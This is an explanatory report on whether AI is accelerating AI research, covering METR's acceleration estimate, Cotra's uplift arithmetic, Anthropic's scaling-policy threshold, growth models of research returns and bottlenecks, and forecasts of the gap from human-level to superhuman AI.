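Progress can also speed up for reasons largely unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Such a new training method could raise the index sharply even if AI had not helped invent it.

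Publicly released models also give weaker evidence that progress is accelerating. thezvi grants that someone looking only at those models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Epoch's public index, which covers all developers, has risen fairly steadily since late 2024. METR's higher estimate depends partly on unreleased Anthropic models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026.

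Including these models makes sense if the aim is to measure progress inside the company, but it requires dating every model the same way. Suppose Anthropic normally releases a model three months after training it. If analysts dated old models by release and new ones by the end of training, fifteen months of ordinary progress would appear to take twelve, making progress look 1.25 times as fast as it was. Outsiders will be able to test part of METR's finding when Anthropic releases the newer models.

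METR notes that it may instead be underestimating the acceleration if AI takes over more research tasks and progress speeds up further.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have increased researchers' output by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a three-step argument to estimate how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

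First, capability depends on both training compute and software progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to account for all of the acceleration. Write A for the overall acceleration and s for the share of earlier progress that came from software. Software progress then has to become

1 + (A − 1)/s

times as fast. With A = 2, this gives 3 if software had accounted for half of earlier progress and 2.5 if it had accounted for two-thirds. Cotra widens this to 2–3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

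Second, finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. Cotra uses the Cobb–Douglas formula again, with researchers' labour and experiment compute weighted equally. If compute isn't growing any faster than before, the speed of software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore estimates that the uplift needed today is perhaps 10 times, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

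An invented example shows how the third step might get her there. Suppose research input (the square root of labour times compute) has to grow by 50% a year to keep software progress at its old pace, and that hiring and new chips supply that growth. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, researchers have used up fifteen months' worth of ideas, nine more than usual. Maintaining even the old pace would then take about 1.36 times as much input as hiring and chips provide. If AI has to make up the difference through labour alone, the labour uplift needed for 2.5 times the old pace rises by a factor of 1.36², from 6.25 to about 11.5.

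Small changes to the starting figure make a large difference. The next table uses only the first two steps, and assumes that software had accounted for half of earlier progress:

| Acceleration caused by AI | Software progress must be | Uplift to labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times as fast | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times as fast | 9 times |
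| 3 times | 5 times as fast | 25 times |

METR's range of plausible accelerations runs from fairly modest to enormous. Its central estimate is a speedup of about 6 times, after removing the part that AI didn't cause but before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

The equal weighting in the second step is also a guess. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires an uplift of 6.25 if labour has a weight of 0.5, about 3.7 if the weight is 0.7, and about 21 if it is 0.3.

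The calculation also assumes that experiment compute hasn't grown faster than before. METR's statement that compute didn't drive the acceleration is about training compute. If Anthropic had used 50% more compute for experiments than the old trend predicts, an uplift of 6.25 would fall to about 4.2. AI could have a similar effect by reducing the compute each experiment needs, since halving that amount is equivalent to doubling the compute for experiments.

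### Does the staff's estimate confirm it?

Cotra's result of about 10 and the 12 that Anthropic's staff report measure different things, though Cotra notes that they are surprisingly close. The staff were estimating their own productivity with the newest model. Cotra's uplift is closer to putting every researcher in a "time warp bubble" where they get ten days of thinking, reading and typing for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because large teams are less efficient.

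A tenfold uplift is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's August automation figures, because it would leave people only 10% of the time they once needed for the same work. Even if the 26% of the work that Claude leads took them no time, they would have to do the other 74% about 7.4 times as fast. That may be possible for coding, but it seems less likely for deciding what to try next or interpreting a confusing result. These figures don't rule out a tenfold uplift, though, because Claude may have led more of the work by October, and people can also switch to research that AI makes easy.

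The 1.9-fold acceleration covers a whole year, during which staff estimates of AI's uplift rose from about 2 to about 12. If half of earlier progress came from software, Cotra's first two steps imply that an uplift of 2 would make overall progress 1.2 times as fast, and an uplift of 12 would make it 2.2 times as fast. If the staff were right throughout, AI should have caused an average acceleration somewhat below 1.9. That fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025, but it would also fit if the index overstates progress.

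An uplift of several times is therefore better supported than a tenfold one. It follows from METR's central estimate under a fairly wide range of assumptions, while a tenfold uplift requires both a true doubling and a large adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Whether progress has really doubled matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling risks from increasingly capable models. In the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra summarises it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

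- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- AI automating that research is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's statements have moved towards this threshold. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident in that judgement than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR reviewed the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

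The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's figure of 1.9, published later that week, included newer models, so the difference from the Haiku estimate doesn't mean that progress sped up in the meantime.

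Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her case is good because the policy only requires that Anthropic *expect* a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause. But METR's ratio of 1.9 is slightly less than 2, and its baseline isn't necessarily the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had an earlier period of faster progress, the ratio under its policy would be lower than METR's.

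McCandlish said on 5 November that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands relative to the policy.

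## Modelling the feedback from better AI to faster research

METR found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before over one year, but this doesn't show whether such a speed-up would sustain itself or fade. That depends on whether each improvement in AI adds more research effort than the next one requires, which Thorstad's objection left open. Economists have a simple model for this.

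### The growth equation and r

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI research. With a constant added for the units, their equation is:

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a company gets from a fixed amount of compute.
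- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is research effort, counted as the number of researchers, human or AI.
- λ sets how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, so λ = 1 means that nothing is lost. Below 1, some researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.
- c is a constant that depends on the units.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

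growth rate = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

The growth rate of software efficiency, A, rises with research effort and falls as the easy ideas run out. Each time A doubles, effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to keep the growth rate steady. The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. At r = 0.5, each doubling of A takes a fourfold increase in cumulative effort.

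As long as people do the research, extra effort has to come from hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, the effort comes from the software itself. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = k × A, where k is the number of researchers per unit of A. The growth rate becomes:

growth rate = c × k^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1.

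Better software translates directly into more researchers when A measures how efficiently an AI of a given ability uses compute to run. But many improvements reduce the compute needed to train such an AI, and a company with fixed compute would use them to train a more capable AI rather than to run more copies. For that case, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, though they admit this is questionable.

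### What different values of r imply

Suppose that research loses no efficiency when done in parallel (λ = 1) and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months as the time software progress currently takes to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability.

| r | Effort needed to keep growth steady after A doubles | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
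|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 20 years | infinite |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 3.8 years | infinite |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 28 months | 41 months |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 times | 15 months | 16 months |

Doubling A doubles the effort. At r = 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort as the last, so it takes 2.69/2, or 1.35, times as long. At r = 1.9, twice the effort is more than the next doubling needs, so each doubling takes 0.72 times as long as the one before.

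If each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as in Chalmers's example of machines that each run twice as fast as the last. At r = 1.9, the total time is 4.5 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.72), or about 16 months, after which software efficiency becomes infinite according to the equation.

No real process can double infinitely many times in a finite period. All the doublings after the tenth would have to fit into 18 days, and they would still require running experiments and training models. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence, that hardware can only operate so fast, and that r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The equation must therefore stop describing the world by the time its result becomes infinite, though it could still describe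 the first several doublings well.

In their own example, Chan and colleagues average three estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling take 76% as long as the last. Software progress would become ten times faster after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. With the same r and λ = 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, so r determines whether progress accelerates but doesn't by itself determine how quickly.

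An r below 1 doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion either. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, while frontier companies employ thousands. Suppose full automation multiplies research effort by only 100, with r at 0.7 and λ at 1. Progress would at first be 100 times faster, then slow with each doubling of software. It would return to its old pace after about 13 months, by which time software would have doubled more than 15 times, equal to nearly six years of progress at today's rate. With λ at 0.5, the same progress would take about 25 months. This calculation ignores every bottleneck, but it implies that an explosion can be large even with r below 1, when progress slows with each doubling instead of speeding up as it would with r above 1.

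### Estimating r

While growth is steady, λ times the growth rate of research effort (E) equals β times the growth rate of software efficiency (A), so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and effort doubles every 12, r is 12/9, or about 1.33.

Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three AI subfields and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists these alongside results from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, from Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and from Ege Erdil and colleagues, and adds a new estimate.

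| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Eth and Davidson | doubling times in several domains | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

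In Ho and Whitfill's third subfield, the 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only their result for language models excludes values below 1. In "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), Eth and Davidson are more confident of an acceleration, since their range starts at 1. They assume that AI research is already fully automated, so their estimate doesn't cover whether AI will get that far.

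These estimates share some weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. If ideas from neighbouring fields contributed and the number of researchers there grew at a different rate, the estimate of r will be too high or too low.

Compute is a bigger problem because it grew rapidly over the same period. Some software improvements help only in large models, so some gains credited to researchers may have depended on having more chips. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 amounts to about 9% a year, continuously compounded. Laboratory staff have recently grown at about 86%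 a year on the same basis, so if only that remainder counted, r would be about 0.1. This is too pessimistic, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would still have a very large stock and would keep the benefits already found at that scale, though it would find fewer new ones.

Estimates could also be too low, since most leave out progress in post-training and in the software around the model. The evidence makes an r above 1 plausible, but it doesn't justify treating 1.2 or 1.9 as a measured property of AI research. The historical data also come from much slower growth than an intelligence explosion would involve, and the equation may not hold at such faster rates.

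### Compute for experiments

The basic equation includes the number of researchers but not the experiments they need. A million AI researchers can't test all their ideas if the company has only enough chips to test a few thousand.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one can stand in for the other. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally at the start, and that labour then rises a hundredfold while experiments stay the same:

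| Elasticity of substitution | Research output rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 |
| 2.58 | about 35 |

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute in 2025, using differences in their relative price. They got 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research compute as the input. When they counted experiments at the scale of frontier models, they got −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A software-driven explosion is easily possible under the first estimate but not possible under the second.

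The two results differ because of an assumption about how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose labour and experiments contribute equally under the Cobb–Douglas formula. If researchers can keep learning from experiments of today's size, better software lets the same chips run more of them. Experiments then multiply along with AI researchers, and the threshold stays at r = 1. But if each experiment has to be, say, a thousandth the size of the frontier training run, better software enlarges the experiments in proportion to that run, and their number never rises. Research effort then grows only with the square root of A, and progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2, which is higher than any of the central estimates above.

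Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Small experiments can mislead, as when the Amazon agents' internal score stopped predicting the competition score. But researchers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and many automated researchers could work on improving those extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That suggests experiments are valuable, but it doesn't show how large they must be.

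But the model also holds the supply of chips fixed, which makes it underestimate how fast progress could be. Worldwide AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and companies can spend the revenue from more capable AI on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops add to the software loop, so progress could accelerate even if the software loop alone wouldn't be enough to accelerate it. The economic loops take longer because they require building factories and data centres.

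### Tasks that resist automation

The equation assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some essential part, that part increasingly sets the pace.

Tadepalli works out the limit. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, L the number of human researchers and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed the output of this many people working without AI:

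L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0, every task is indispensable, and if AI does 90% of them, the formula gives Thorstad's limit of 10 times. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, borrowed from a model of the whole economy. At that value, more of the easy tasks can partly make up for less of the hard ones, and the limit at 90% rises to about 370 times. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is about the value of σ, which nobody has measured for AI research.

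The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks, so an explosion doesn't require AI to do everything if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research produces explosive growth even though humans still do some tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a related way for progress to stall, which they call a "growth spurt". AI might be good at improving one part of the training process but useless at improving another. If two parts each use half the compute and AI reduces one part's use to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, kernels that use a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. A company could measure a real acceleration during such a spurt and see it end once AI could not improve the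 easy part any further.

The acceleration could also be real and lasting but confined to a few abilities. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, and these tend to be ones that can be scored automatically, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, acceleration in these narrow abilities is more likely than broad acceleration. Anyone who expects the loop to produce superhuman general intelligence therefore needs a further argument that the gains will spread to other abilities.

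### Training time and the length of a generation

Growth in the standard model is continuous, as though every improvement immediately made the AIs doing the research better. In practice, many improvements take effect only once the next AI is trained, and a frontier training run can take three months or more.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the *generation time* and shows that it changes the mathematics. To see how, take the case of r = 1.9, but suppose that gains reach the AI researchers only when a new model is finished, every three months:

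| Months | Efficiency with continuous feedback | Efficiency with a new model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 300 | 14 |
| 16 | reaches infinity | 14 |
| 18 | – | 41 |
| 21 | – | 180 |
| 24 | – | 1,900 |

If a new model appears every three months, growth is still very fast, and each generation gains more than the last. But growth never becomes infinite, because only finitely many models appear before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

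Ord proves that capability can become infinite in finite time only if it grows without bound over successive generations and the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so capability can't become infinite in finite time, however much each generation improves. The total is finite if the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, and then even small, shrinking gains can be enough, provided capability still grows without bound.

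The time between AI generations can't shrink to nothing. Designing a new chipmaking technology takes decades, and improving pre-training takes months. Rewriting the program around a model can take seconds, but that program is a small part of what makes an AI better, so repeated rewrites soon stop producing gains. Developers could avoid some retraining by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, and more efficient training would shorten each run. Nobody has direct evidence of how much either approach could shorten the time between generations.

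Ord therefore considers a different path plausible, in which progress starts at a steady exponential rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and growth speeds up. This acceleration lasts only until generations can't get any shorter. Growth then settles at a new, much faster exponential rate, and eventually levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

This makes an explosion hard to recognise from inside. Suppose a capability measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. It is clearly accelerating, but if the pattern continued, the measure would still be finite at every future date. Ord concludes that evidence of r above 1 over a limited period counts in favour of an explosion without confirming one, and that r below 1 counts against it without ruling it out. (He writes r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of λ/β. Both cross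 1 at the same point, but their values aren't otherwise interchangeable.)

He also warns that some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If an AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task METR uses, its time horizon would be infinite, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

AI progress could be unsafe even without infinite growth. If AI permanently made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the previous rate.

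### More researchers or better ones

The standard model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough poor researchers always equal one excellent researcher. Tadepalli, who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. He notes that under this model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

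Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress:

- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- *Efficiency* is how much research output a unit of compute produces on the tasks that AI can do.

An intelligence explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Capability gains alone let AI take on more tasks, but the company then has to spread the same AI workforce across them. Efficiency gains play the role of population growth, because they are the only way to increase the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips.

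Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year, and gets 1.07. (These are continuous rates, so 0.92 means that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold each year.)

Capability is harder to measure because no one has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. From METR's data on how long tasks take people, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute. This gives a capability return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

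He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 49% figure describes how often the conditions hold across ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

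He considers the finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. But this result depends on how he combined four very different estimates of efficiency progress. He gives half the weight to a study of falling prices for running open-weight models, which gives a rate of 1.17 a year, and a sixth to the 9% left over from Gundlach and colleagues' analysis. Dropping the 9% estimate and keeping the relative weights of the others raises the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26.

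The capability figure has problems too. The estimate of how research time is spread across long tasks comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Starting the same calculation at one hour reduces the capability return from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks are also scored automatically, and OpenAI's results suggest that agents are much less reliable on real research.

His model only partly answers the objection that prompted it, because within a single task it still treats better work the same as more efficient work. If an AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as a gain in efficiency on that task. The model also leaves out experiment compute and never allows full automation. Its main contribution is the argument that a high r for efficiency isn't enough by itself, which applies to most of the estimates in the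 earlier table.

### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues test the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the research. They call it self-sustaining if better AI could keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. The test multiplies three quantities:

1. *Returns to research*: how much software efficiency rises when research effort rises. They assume that both have been tripling every year, which gives a return of 1.
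2. *Effect of software on capability*: in Epoch's data, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the capability index, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same.
3. *Effect of capability on research*: how much more research a company gets done for each extra point on the index.

For the loop to sustain itself, the 4.5 points gained from doubling software efficiency have to double research effort, which requires about 15% more research per point. To test whether AI helps that much, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume no uplift from the first model and, for the second, use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, less than the 15% needed, so the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining.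 At that rate, doubling software efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 1.5.

They think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, which would put the loop even further from the threshold. Another of their formulas also suggests that the loop falls short. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a measure of the value of better models relative to more copies. They put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3, so a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. Companies don't publish this share.

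However, the conclusion is sensitive to the assumed return of 1. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress as high as tenfold a year. If the highest estimate were right and research effort still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. But OpenAI says the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, which would mean the return is lower.

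Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they expect the true figure to be rising. Staff estimates at Anthropic tripled between April and October 2026, from 4 to 12. If the company's models gained 7 index points in that time, matching the pace of Epoch's public index, research effort rose by about 17% per point, just over the threshold. If they gained 14, as METR's near-doubling of progress would suggest, it rose by only 8%. These polls are too weak to show which figure is right, but they make it unsafe to treat the 9% as current.

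### Data that would settle the disagreements

Most of the missing numbers exist inside AI companies, or the companies could produce them.

| Disagreement | Useful data |
|---|---|
| Is r above 1? | Compute needed to reach fixed scores, for recent models of several sizes, and growth in each kind of research spending |
| Do experiments have to grow with frontier models? | How well results at each scale predict results at the next |
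| Which tasks still need people? | A list of research tasks with the time spent on each and how far AI can do it |
| How short can a generation become? | Time from one model to the next, for pre-training and for reinforcement learning |
| Is the loop self-sustaining now? | Research completed with a new model, compared with its predecessor |

In Tadepalli's model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The model leaves out experiments, so it can't show how valuable data on them would be. If experiments have to grow with frontier models, even a precise, high estimate of efficiency progress would not establish that an explosion is possible.

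Some of the data would be easy to publish. Anthropic rated 378 kinds of task for its R&D Automation Index but has released only the totals. Tadepalli says this is why he couldn't use the data.

A direct test of the compute bottleneck would cost more. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. Using AI researchers in place of people would make this cheaper. The cheapest version is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, AI labour is unlikely to start an explosion on today's chips.

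## Forecasting the time from human-level to superhuman AI

Nobody has published results from tests like these, so every estimate of how long the step from human-level to superhuman AI would take is partly guesswork. Forecasters make these estimates by asking people, by dividing the step into milestones and estimating the time between them, or by extending a measured trend.

Forecasts based on surveys, milestones or trends all need a start point and an end point. Survey questions describe these points in words, which works only if all respondents interpret the descriptions the same way. A milestone has to be an event that people could recognise when it happens. A trend can start from today's value, but the forecaster still has to decide which value would count as superhuman.

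### Asking people

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers and others interested in the subject in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of about 550 people answered. The survey asked how long it would take to get from a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person to one that greatly surpasses every person in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within 2 years and a 75% chance within 30 years. A straight line between those two answers gives a 50% chance within about 19 years. Respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers were more doubtful, with medians of 5% for 2 years and 50% for 30 years.

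On the forecasting website Metaculus, the user casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asks for the length of the gap directly. The clock starts with "weak AGI", a single system that can do four things:

- pass a specified kind of Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to
- match the top quarter of American school-leavers in the mathematics part of the SAT exam
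- explore every room of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

It stops when an AI can do any task that people could do in 2021 as well as the best people in each field, either itself or through machines it has designed. The examples include professional sport, serving food and science worthy of a Nobel Prize. A companion question starts at the same point but ends with a superintelligent "oracle", which only has to answer questions.

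| Reading | Median months from weak AGI to superintelligent AI | Median months from weak AGI to superintelligent oracle |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 19.7 |
| October 2025 | 32.6 | 22.4 |
| November 2025 | – | 21.2 |

The forecasts are spread widely around the medians. By November 2024, 283 people had answered casens's question. Their combined forecast gave a 25% chance of a gap shorter than 12 months and a 25% chance of one longer than 142 months, including about a 10% chance of one longer than 50 years. The oracle forecast in Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) comes from 239 people, who weren't necessarily among those 283.

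The choice of end point accounts for much of the gap. In November 2024, forecasters expected superintelligent AI to take 22 months longer than a superintelligent oracle, probably because it would need robots. The oracle question is therefore more relevant to cognitive tasks.

The starting point also distorts the answer. Weak AGI is far below human-level AI in most respects, so the forecast gap includes the time it takes to get from one to the other. But an AI could pass human level at most things and still not meet the weak AGI criteria because it fails at one old video game. Suppose an AI reaches human level in January 2028 and becomes superhuman at cognitive tasks in January 2029, a gap of 12 months. If a system had met the weak AGI criteria in January 2027, forecasters counting from then would record 24 months. If no system met the last criterion until October 2028, they would record 3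 months for the same history. Requiring robots that can play professional football might add several years to either figure.

The expected start date has also moved later. In October 2025 the Metaculus median for weak AGI was September 2027, and by July 2026 it was August 2028, even though AI had improved quickly over those months. Adding the median gap to the median start date wouldn't give a proper forecast of superintelligence, because the medians of skewed distributions generally don't sum to the median of the total, and a later start may be followed by a shorter gap.

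Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls "AGI" and "superintelligence" very slippery terms and suggests measuring effects on the world instead. Forecasters would assume that AI can automate all the intellectual work scientists and engineers do on things like batteries, materials and spacecraft, then estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. These estimates would show a disagreement that dates for AGI hide. Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI very soon also expect it to take a long time to transform the physical world.

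### What AI researchers say in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and gradually takes over more of the research. Their predictions diverged about what happens once AI works autonomously.

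Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 were somewhat sceptical of explosive growth. Eleven named compute as a possible limit and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can generate plenty of both.

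Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Those at the companies said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Some interviewees also said that believers tend to join these companies, which need to impress investors. Academics described the opposite pressure. One said that anyone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

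The numbers can't be treated as a poll, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviews are more useful for the signs of automated research that participants said they would look for, some of which have since appeared. These included a time horizon of 40 hours and AI that gives researchers a tenfold uplift. By November 2026, press reports put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, and Anthropic's staff were reporting a twelvefold uplift. Both measures have serious weaknesses. Since people were still directing the research, either the signs were too easy to meet or the measurements were too high. Forecasts based on milestones can go wrong in the same two ways.

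### From compute to jobs: Davidson's model

Tom Davidson published an early detailed model of the gap between human-level and superhuman AI in 2023, while at the funder Open Philanthropy. It extends "Bio Anchors", Cotra's 2020 forecast of how much compute training an AGI would take and when developers could afford it. Davidson added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest.

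According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do 100%. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. His best guess was that an AI able to do all jobs would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20%, counting better algorithms as extra compute. Effective compute would have to grow 22-fold every year to increase that much in three years, so the forecast depends on AI speeding up progress in both hardware and software.

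"Could do" here means that the AI is capable enough in theory, even if no company has adapted it to the job. That makes the 20% mark hard to observe, so two people could disagree by years about when AI passed it. The feedback loop moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, and even 2043 now seems late, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. An error in that date wouldn't show that the four-year gap is wrong, but it would reduce confidence in the compute requirements used to estimate both.

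### The method behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, uses milestones based on how well AI can do AI research. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the work of the best software engineers at an AI company, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for AI research as a whole. The next is an AI far better than any person at AI research, followed by superintelligence.

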